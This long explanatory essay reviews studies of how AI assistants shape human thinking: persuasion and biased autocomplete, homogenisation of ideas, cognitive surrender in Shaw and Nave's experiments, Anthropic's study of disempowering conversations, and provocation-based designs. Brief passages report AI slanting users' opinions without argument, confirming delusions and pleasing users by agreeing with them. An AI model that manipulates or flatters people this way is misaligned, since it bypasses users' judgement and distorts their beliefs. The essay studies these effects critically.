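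Telling people about an influence and seeing whether it still works is not enough to test for manipulation, because influence can survive a warning for different reasons. DebunkBot passes this test, since people who knew its purpose still found its evidence convincing. Biased autocomplete also still works after a warning, but probably because people can't detect or undo the effect, which makes it more worrying. The test should therefore also check whether the influence depends on the quality of the reasons. The debunking chats stopped working when the evidence was removed, whereas the autocomplete often changed views without offering much of an argument.

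A biased assistant thus bypasses people's judgement, even if nobody intends it to. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and point out that a model may favour some opinions by accident. Some philosophers would say that an accidental slant isn't manipulation, because manipulation requires a manipulator. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't make the writer any better off. A shared slant could also make many people's writing more alike.

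For someone testing an idea, showing a model a finished draft is different in practice from drafting with its suggestions switched on. A councillor who writes out her case first has at least had to find her own reasons before she sees the model's.

### Do the effects carry over to daily life?

These experiments may overstate how much chatbots change opinions. Researchers recruited people, paid most of them and had them talk to a persuasive chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political discussion with an AI, the kind that persuaded people most. Outside the experiments, friends, news and rival campaigns also push people in other directions. Nature Asia cautions that the findings from the election experiments may not hold in real political environments.

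If one voter in 20 had a conversation that moved them 9.4 points, the average opinion across all voters would move by less than half a point. Participants in the British study kept only 36% to 42% of the change a month after talking to GPT-4o. At that rate, the average shift across all voters would shrink to about 0.2 points.

One reply is that people were more willing to talk than the critics suppose. The British participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they went on for seven on average. It is also unclear whether knowing about the persuasion made them easier to persuade. People might be more guarded when they know that a chatbot is meant to change their mind than when they ask it an ordinary question at home.

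Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by about nine points at most, even with models that had changed private belief a lot. If people had simply been trying to please the researchers, their stated beliefs and their willingness to post should both have shifted. The result also suggests that people are more careful about spreading a doubtful claim than about believing it, although nobody actually posted anything.

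The experiments that followed the attacks on Trump and Kirk were a little closer to ordinary life, because people were still making up their minds about events in the news. But the researchers again started the conversations, and the effects were smaller than in the original study.

The critics' point about attention applies least to writing assistants. A campaign chatbot needs users who want to discuss politics, while autocomplete is already there when people write an email or a post. Its effect on any one person may be modest, but the warnings researchers have tried did not prevent it.

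## Brainstorming experiments: do AI-assisted ideas become alike?

A writing assistant that nudges one person's views may have little effect on public debate, but many people use the same few models. If those models nudge everyone the same way, a group may have fewer different ideas. Researchers call this homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas or wording among people who use the same or similar AI systems.

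A user can't easily notice when AI makes people's ideas more alike. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI. The loss of variety appeared only when the researchers looked at everyone's ideas together.

### Better stories that resemble each other

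In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly divided the writers into three groups. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers couldn't copy and paste it. Of the writers who could ask for ideas, 88% asked for at least one.

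Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They scored each story for novelty and for usefulness, defined as how well it suited young readers and whether it could become a published book. The table compares the AI groups with the people who wrote alone.

| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
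| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | 0.87 points higher | 0.72 points higher |

Less creative writers gained the most. Before writing, everyone took a quick creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. Access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% among low scorers, bringing them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

The similarity scores of stories written without AI covered only about eight points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the rise in similarity was roughly a tenth of that range. The effect is modest, and someone who read two of the stories probably wouldn't notice it.

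### How researchers measure similarity

To compare texts, researchers use a model that turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The fraction equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

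Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose each story has only two, one for how much it is about sailing and one for how much it is about monsters. Ana's story is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1) and Chloe's is (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity is equal to the top of the fraction. It is 0 for Ana and Ben, 0.6 for Ana and Chloe, and 0.8 for Ben and Chloe, and the average of the three is 0.47.

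Now suppose a chatbot suggests a sea monster to all three. Ana's story becomes (0.8, 0.6), Ben's becomes (0.6, 0.8) and Chloe's stays the same. The three similarities are now 0.96, 0.96 and 1, an average of 0.97. Readers may well prefer Ana's and Ben's new stories to their old ones, but the three stories used to be different and are now versions of the same one.

Many studies average over pairs this way, but Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average vector of the other stories in its group.

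A group can lose more from having less varied ideas than it gains from having better ones. Suppose ten people each propose a different way to cut traffic, and each proposal independently has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a chatbot gives all ten the same idea, with a 30% chance of working, everyone has a better proposal, but the group's chance of success falls to 30%. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person has a reason to do something that leaves the group worse off. Their results were far less extreme than this example.

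### Toys, festivals and food

In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments and found a larger effect. Each participant in those experiments had submitted one idea, such as a gift or a new use for a household item, with or without ChatGPT's help.

In one task, people invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas people produced without AI were all unique, according to Penn Today. This was the most striking example, but HR Dive reports that ChatGPT consistently narrowed the range of ideas across five experiments. The experiments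 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's.

Homogenisation can also pull one group towards another's habits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

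The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The researchers trained a simple program to guess the writer's country from the text. Its accuracy was 90.6% on texts written without AI and 83.5% on those written with it. On the emails, which contain few obvious references to food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it.

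Most of the movement was towards American writing. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both countries, so they did more than correct Indian writers' grammar. The study was small, though, and its main statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is, because it treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people had written them.

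### Different models with similar answers

Using different models may not avoid this, because their answers are often similar too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

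In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked language models for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally low. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style, but some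 remains unexplained.

The critics accept that most of the models' answers compare time to a river. The river appeared in 90% of the original answers they re-examined and in 80% of new answers from 15 other models. But they point out that answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reflecting how people write. Nobody has measured how often people given the same request would choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

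Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges, which is more relevant to criticism. They collected ratings of each answer from 25 people and compared the average with models' scores. The models' scores matched the average less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were about equally good. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal answers. But if a model consistently prefers one of two equally good plans, people who consult it will tend to choose that one.

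### If everyone has the same critic

In most of these experiments, the AI gave people suggestions. People who test ideas on an AI bring their own ideas, so as a group they should start with more variety. They could still lose that variety by responding to the same objections. The AI reviews of scientific papers described earlier overlapped much more than the human reviews did.

Suppose councillors in five towns each propose free buses, and a chatbot tells all of them that the new passengers will mostly be people who used to walk. If that is true, they should all reconsider, and the loss of variety does no harm. If it is false, all five may drop a good plan, and no town will run the trial that could have exposed the mistake. If each town had its own human critic, and each critic independently rejected good plans 40% of the time, the chance that all five towns would drop a good plan would be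 about 1%. That chance rises to 40% if the towns share one critic that has the same error rate and gives them all the same answer. A fault that the shared critic overlooks could also survive in every town.

Youngblood and colleagues make a similar argument about people who use one model both to propose ideas and to rank them. Each person appears to choose independently, but their choices become correlated.

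The closest test of this comes from online chess. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,000 players on a site where a program can review a finished game, rating every move and showing the best one. Players who use it more may also differ in other ways, so Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the site as natural experiments. They concluded that the feedback caused players to converge on common strategies but did not, on average, make them better at chess.

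That is evidence that feedback on people's own work can reduce variety. But the program supplies the best move along with the criticism, so players may have copied its suggestions. The program is also much more reliable about chess than a chatbot is about transport policy. No comparable experiment on criticism from language models appears to exist. Researchers could run one by having people write proposals, giving half the writers a model's objections without suggested changes, and comparing how similar the revised proposals are within each group. They would also need to check whether the lost ideas had been any good.

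### What happened in Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and similar programs soon became available to players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 to see what changed.

They used another superhuman program to estimate a player's chance of winning after the player's move and after the best available move. If the player's move gave a 52% chance and the best one 55%, the move scored 97 out of 100. To measure novelty, they looked at how early in the game a player's moves stopped matching any recorded sequence.

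The quality of moves had barely changed for decades, but it rose quickly after 2016, and players began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones before 2016 and about 0.1 points lower afterwards.

Players had not simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of their moves differed from the one the program would have chosen, and these improved too. Their replies also improved when an opponent had just made a move the program wouldn't have chosen, which would have interrupted a memorised sequence.

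Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the better play. The evidence that the programs themselves helped is stronger. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

But play can become more novel and less varied at the same time, as it would if a hundred players all adopted the same new opening. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017.

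*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) measured the variety of openings directly, using the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. Variety rose moderately when Go AI programs arrived. Openings also changed unusually fast around 2018, but only briefly. They are still less varied than in the 1960s and 1970s, but AI can't have started that decline, because variety reached its lowest point in 2012. Beheim links the decline to players moving from many small communities into a few large ones.

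Go differs from brainstorming in ways that may have helped. Players soon find out whether a new move wins games, but someone who writes a story or a policy may never get such a clear result. Go players also have to play without the program, so they need to understand an idea well enough to use it when the position changes. The strongest Go programs learned by playing against themselves, which let them find good moves that people had neglected, while language models learn mostly from what people have already written.

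These differences can't be the whole explanation, because most of them also apply to chess, where Riedl and Bogert found a loss of variety. The two results may be compatible, since Shin and colleagues measured novelty and studied professionals, who have more reason than casual players to surprise their opponents.

### Ways to keep ideas varied

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. In the most effective one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers varied.

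It is less clear that the models produced more ideas. A language model sorted the answers by their main idea. With the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers it could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, and that rise could be due to chance. The share of answers the sorting model couldn't classify also roughly doubled. Someone who asks for unusual objections might therefore get some familiar ones, worded differently.

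*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers used ten personas to generate 300 story plots and gave some writers access to the plots. They concluded that varied personas can reduce the loss of variety, and that the loss may come from giving everyone the same set-up. Doshi and Hauser had sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer with the same topic. Real users word their requests differently, although Jiang and colleagues found that even paraphrased requests could produce identical phrases.

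According to Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke recommends trying five models and suggests that teams start with human ideas before bringing in AI. Using several models may help less than he hopes if their answers are as similar as Jiang and colleagues found.

Some evidence supports starting with human ideas. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories without AI on one day and with it on the next. The score for how similar the stories were in genre was 0.532 without AI and about 0.59 when the AI took over most of the creative work. When people still took part in finding the idea and outlining the story, the score didn't change significantly (0.533 in one version and 0.527 in another). Genre is a crude measure, since two adventure stories can have little else in common. Also, people who share the work with an AI haven't necessarily thought of their own ideas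 first.

Variety can also recover when people and AI build on each other's work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) describes networks in which participants repeatedly chose and rewrote each other's stories. AI-only networks started with the most varied stories but became less varied over time, while mixed networks started with less variety and ended with the most. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that the AI kept introducing new material while people preserved characters and plots that the AI would have discarded.

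These remedies are all for generating ideas, and none has been tested in a comparable way for criticism. Even for ideas, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of people, tasks and AI systems. A council could still easily try the most plausible remedy by having each member write down their own objections to the bus plan before anyone asks a chatbot for more.

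## Experiments on people who let an AI do the thinking

A council member who can get objections from a chatbot in seconds may not bother to write her own first. Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to an external aid, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish this from "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Someone who offloads keeps reasoning while using the AI's output. People who test ideas on an AI also have to keep reasoning to decide whether each objection is right.

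### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, gave 359 people seven problems designed to bring a wrong answer quickly to mind. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

One group of 121 people worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT next to each problem and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer to about half the problems, chosen at random, and the correct answer to the rest, each time with a short, confident explanation.

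People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Constantin wrote in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (2026) that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure excludes the problems on which they never opened the chat. If those problems are included, people followed the chatbot's wrong answer about 42% of the time.

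Even the 42% includes many people the chatbot didn't mislead. It gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of by themselves, and those who worked alone got 54% of the problems wrong. If people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, the published scores imply that for every 100 wrong answers they read, they missed about 27 problems they would have got right without the chatbot. They would have got most of the other 73 wrong anyway.

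The table shows the share of problems people solved, including those on which they ignored the chatbot. Its last two rows come from a later experiment with rewards.

| Group | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

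On average, people in the first experiment solved about 51% of the problems with the chatbot, compared with 46% alone, even though half of its answers were wrong. If they had followed it at the same rates regardless of its accuracy, it would have improved their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

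More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who worked alone. Confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per problem. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when its answers were right and from 20% to 12% when they were wrong. People working alone under the same limit were right 33% of the time, so hurried chatbot users did much better than that when the chatbot was right and much worse when it was wrong.

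The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would be more careful if they were paid for correct answers. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they read, compared with 20% in the unrewarded group.

The apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the rewarded group also solved far more problems alone. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, accuracy fell below the level for working alone by about 19 points in the rewarded group and about 12 in the unrewarded group. Rewards and feedback made people think harder in general, but didn't clearly reduce the harm from bad advice. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem alone. Shaw and Nave also gave the rewards and feedback together, so nobody can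 tell which one helped. Someone testing a business plan has plenty of incentive to get it right, but may wait years for feedback.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong answers, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short intelligence test were harder to mislead.

When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave classify all these cases as surrender, but they could not observe what people were thinking. Their count would include people who studied the explanation and found it convincing, and people who had already thought of the same wrong answer. The word "surrender" may therefore exaggerate how often people stopped thinking.

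### When the AI goes away

Even if an AI's answers are always correct, people may get worse at working without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people. One group could use a GPT-5 assistant while solving a series of problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

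The effect size in the table is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Effect size | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
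| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but in the AI group even someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people using an easy test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The effect on solving problems was then less than half as large, and the difference in skipping problems could have been due to chance.

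The control group had also practised more. They had worked through the earlier problems themselves and seen the solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. Some of the gap may therefore come from the AI group having practised less, rather than from a loss of ability. Participants also lost no money by skipping problems, so people with something at stake might persist longer. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of use.

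How people used the assistant seems to matter. At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

However, people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, scoring 12 points higher than the control group, which also worked unaided. More able or determined people may be less inclined to ask for answers. The groups had similar scores on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, which may have been too few to reveal such a difference.

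Asking a model for objections to a finished draft is like asking for a hint, because the author still has to work out what to do about them. Asking it to fix the draft as well is closer to asking for the answer. This is only an analogy, because Liu and colleagues did not test criticism.

### Evidence from education

In a field trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared a plain GPT-4 chatbot with a tutoring version among Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Students who used the plain version later did worse without it. According to Liu and colleagues, the tutoring version, which supported students' own work, partly reduced this harm.

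Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues included this trial in their March 2026 review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. They concluded that tutoring tools that reason step by step instead of giving answers showed more promise than general chatbots. But they found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence, meaning evidence that can separate the effect of the AI from other differences between students.

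Stanford's AI Hub for Education published an update in November, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). By then the Hub's collection had grown to 1,686 papers, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 of them, about 3%, as strong causal evidence. A language model first screened the new papers and researchers checked only those it passed, so the review may have missed some good studies. Most of the research on students took place in universities, although the review focuses on schools.

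Walker and colleagues found that students generally learned more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. Specialised educational tools did not always beat general chatbots, which weakens the earlier case for tutoring versions of chatbots.

To detect copying, one study in the review compared two kinds of problem on an online mathematics platform. Students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems that relied on graphs were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems.

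In a randomised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, US college students who used AI to learn about an unfamiliar subject did better on later tests, taken without AI, than students who had not had it. The gains were larger among students who had asked it to explain concepts. Those who had asked it to write produced better essays while they had it, but not when they had to write alone. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison between explaining and writing is weaker evidence than the comparison between having AI and not having it.

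The economist David Deming had been pessimistic about AI in education but became more hopeful after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. He thinks AI can be an "exceptional tutor, feedback partner, and critic" for people who do their own thinking first.

A count like this doesn't reflect the size of the effects or the quality of the studies. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in studies combining earlier research on AI in education, all of which had reached positive conclusions. Deming checked whether researchers had been hiding disappointing results. Of the 14 studies that had definitely published their plans in advance, 9 were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. This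 is reassuring, though the sample is small. His overall count also combines several uses of AI, so it can't show how well AI works as a critic.

### Surveys of critical thinking

Surveys provide weaker evidence because they depend on people's descriptions of their own thinking, which may be inaccurate. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025, and Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students in 2026. The knowledge workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used generative AI. But several studies in the Stanford review found that students had a better experience with AI but learned no more, so people's impressions of how AI affects their thinking can be wrong.

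Thinking less is also not necessarily harmful. A worker who reports less effort may have stopped checking important claims or just stopped formatting tables. Researchers would need to test the worker's judgment to tell which.

Michael Gerlich's 2025 study has a different weakness. It examined the correlation between people's use of AI tools and their critical thinking, which can't establish which affects the other. Shaw and Nave's results make it plausible that weaker critical thinkers use AI more. In a questionnaire after the task in their second experiment, people who had used the chatbot more reported enjoying effortful thinking less. A few minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have caused that difference. A survey of such people could find that heavy AI users were weaker critical thinkers even if AI hadn't affected their thinking.

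These surveys cover people's ordinary work over long periods, while most of the experiments last minutes. The surveys are a reason to run longer experiments, but they can't replace those experiments.

### How often people hand over their judgement

Researchers can also look at real conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Anthropic's Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

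- The AI may distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
- The user may leave moral judgements to the AI, asking it who is right in a quarrel or whether they are a good person.
- The user may leave important personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a partner messages that it scripted word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

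When people did hand over moral judgements, they almost always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely argued with it. Conversations that risked distorting beliefs tended to escalate, as Allan Brooks's did, with the user building on each endorsement. In a separate set of conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for harm, which fits the earlier evidence that people like being agreed with.

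The study measures risk more than harm. It found signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regrettable actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

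These low rates are compatible with Shaw and Nave's high ones. If the councillor accepted every objection to her bus plan without checking it, Sharma and colleagues' system would probably not flag the conversation, because nothing in the transcript would show whether she had thought about the objections. The study measures how often people openly ask an AI to run their lives or settle their moral questions, so it provides little evidence of how often they accept its reasoning without checking it.

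### Which skills a person can afford to lose

People have long handed mental work to tools, and they are mostly better off for it. Writing didn't compromise memory and calculators didn't destroy mathematics, according to Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer who doesn't have to do long division can pay more attention to whether the bridge will stand. Sharma and colleagues argue that a sailor who has GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but not control over anything that matters.

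This defence's claim about freed attention has some support. Reyes and Contractor found that students with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. But students don't always use the freed time for something useful. Those on the mathematics platform spent less time on the problems they could paste into a chatbot, and apparently learned less from them.

The comparison with calculators is also limited because a working calculator is almost never wrong. Its user only needs to choose the right calculation and know roughly how large the answer should be. Someone who gets 249.6 for 48 × 52 can tell that the answer should be about 2,500 and that they probably mistyped something. A chatbot can be wrong in ways that look right, so its user needs more knowledge to notice. People can therefore safely lose a skill if they don't need it to tell when the tool has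 failed.

By this standard, the councillor could safely let her spelling go, along with most of the arithmetic in her budget. She has to keep the abilities that let her judge a critique:

- She must know which of her claims support which conclusions. Otherwise she can't tell whether an objection threatens the whole plan or one sentence of it. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs reached the right conclusion by attacking the wrong premise, which only someone who followed the argument could see.
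- She needs enough knowledge of transport to recognise a doubtful claim, and to know where to check it.
- She has to be able to think of objections herself, because a list of faults gives no indication of what it leaves out.
- She has to decide what she cares about. A model can describe how a parking charge would affect motorists, but she and the other councillors have to decide how much that matters.
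- She needs the patience to check many objections when most of them may be wrong. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that getting quick answers may reduce this patience, at least for a while.

Keeping these skills is not enough if she doesn't use them. A person can reject ten cents as the price of the ball just by adding $0.10 and $1.10, and presumably nearly everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments could do that. They rejected bad advice twice as often when they had rewards and feedback, which also suggests that many of them already had the ability.

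Beginners have a harder problem, because they may never acquire the skills. The Stanford review describes Canadian students new to programming who had AI generate complete solutions. They did well on the task but showed little understanding of the code, so they would also have struggled to judge a criticism of it. An experienced programmer who lets an AI write the same code can still draw on years of writing code by hand. The same amount of offloading may therefore harm a novice but not an expert. None of these experiments directly measured whether people who rely on AI become worse at telling a good objection from a bad one.

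## Designs for AI that challenges its user

Many people in Shaw and Nave's experiments could probably have rejected the chatbot's wrong answers with a little arithmetic, but they didn't. Some designers want assistants that push people to use abilities they already have, by criticising or questioning what is on the screen. Others want models with firmer opinions, or new tools for reasoning about public questions. Far fewer of these designs have been tested than proposed.

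### Critiques beside the AI's suggestions

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants AI to act as a "provocateur" because he worries that people accept AI output without thinking about it. In a survey, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found that workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. For part of the remedy, Sarkar (2024) draws on education, citing work by Salomon in which a computer periodically showed students questions such as what image they had formed from a text. The students' reading comprehension improved, and the improvement lasted.

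A provocation is a critique of at most two sentences that software places next to an AI suggestion. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) built provocations into a tool for making shortlists. The user loads a spreadsheet, such as a list of charities applying for grants, and types an aim such as "Prioritize children". A language model then proposes several criteria, each on its own card with a provocation in a yellow box. For example, the provocation for a criterion that favours detailed proposals is that detail doesn't guarantee success. The user can edit the criterion, change its weight or ignore the provocation. The model then checks every charity against the criterion and re-sorts the list.

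The researchers tried this on 24 people, half of whom saw provocations. Each person shortlisted either charities or films for a family evening.

| Measure | With provocations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between people's charity shortlists (1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Overlap between people's film shortlists | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Score on a questionnaire about reflective thinking | 3.31 | 3.59 |
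| Agreement with "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong" (1 to 5) | 3.08 | 4.08 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of the intended effect. People who saw critiques of the AI's suggestions were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong. They may have assumed that the software had already checked the suggestions. The difference may also be a fluke, since the researchers asked more than 30 questions and one or two would probably show a difference this large by chance.

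The case for provocations therefore rests on what people said as they worked. One participant had not considered that a new charity would have no track record until a provocation mentioned it. Others went back to their aims or thought of new criteria. But participants who knew the subject well said the provocations only reflected what they already knew. Some compared them to cookie notices, which they had learned to ignore. Drosos and colleagues acknowledge wanting provocations to succeed and say they discarded many early interpretations to guard against this bias.

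In the talk *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, Sarkar (2025) went further and said designers can "demonstrably reintroduce critical thinking" and reverse the loss of creativity. In his notes, he cites the shortlisting study for both claims but acknowledges that its increase in variety was not statistically significant. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) likewise says such prompts increased people's scrutiny in shortlisting tasks. The shortlisting study had 24 participants and mostly null results, so it is a good reason to run a larger study but can't support claims this strong.

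Sarkar also demonstrated a prototype that comes closer to testing a person's own ideas. An employee reads an industry report, outlines her argument and writes parts of a proposal herself. The prototype shows her provocations at each stage. While she writes, they point out fallacies and offer counterarguments instead of finishing her sentences. She can dismiss any of them, and Sarkar thinks someone who understands their work well enough to reject a critique confidently has still benefited from it.

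### Questions that people have to answer

People can ignore a yellow box, so some designers make the user do something before continuing. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. A surgical checklist is a familiar example outside computing.

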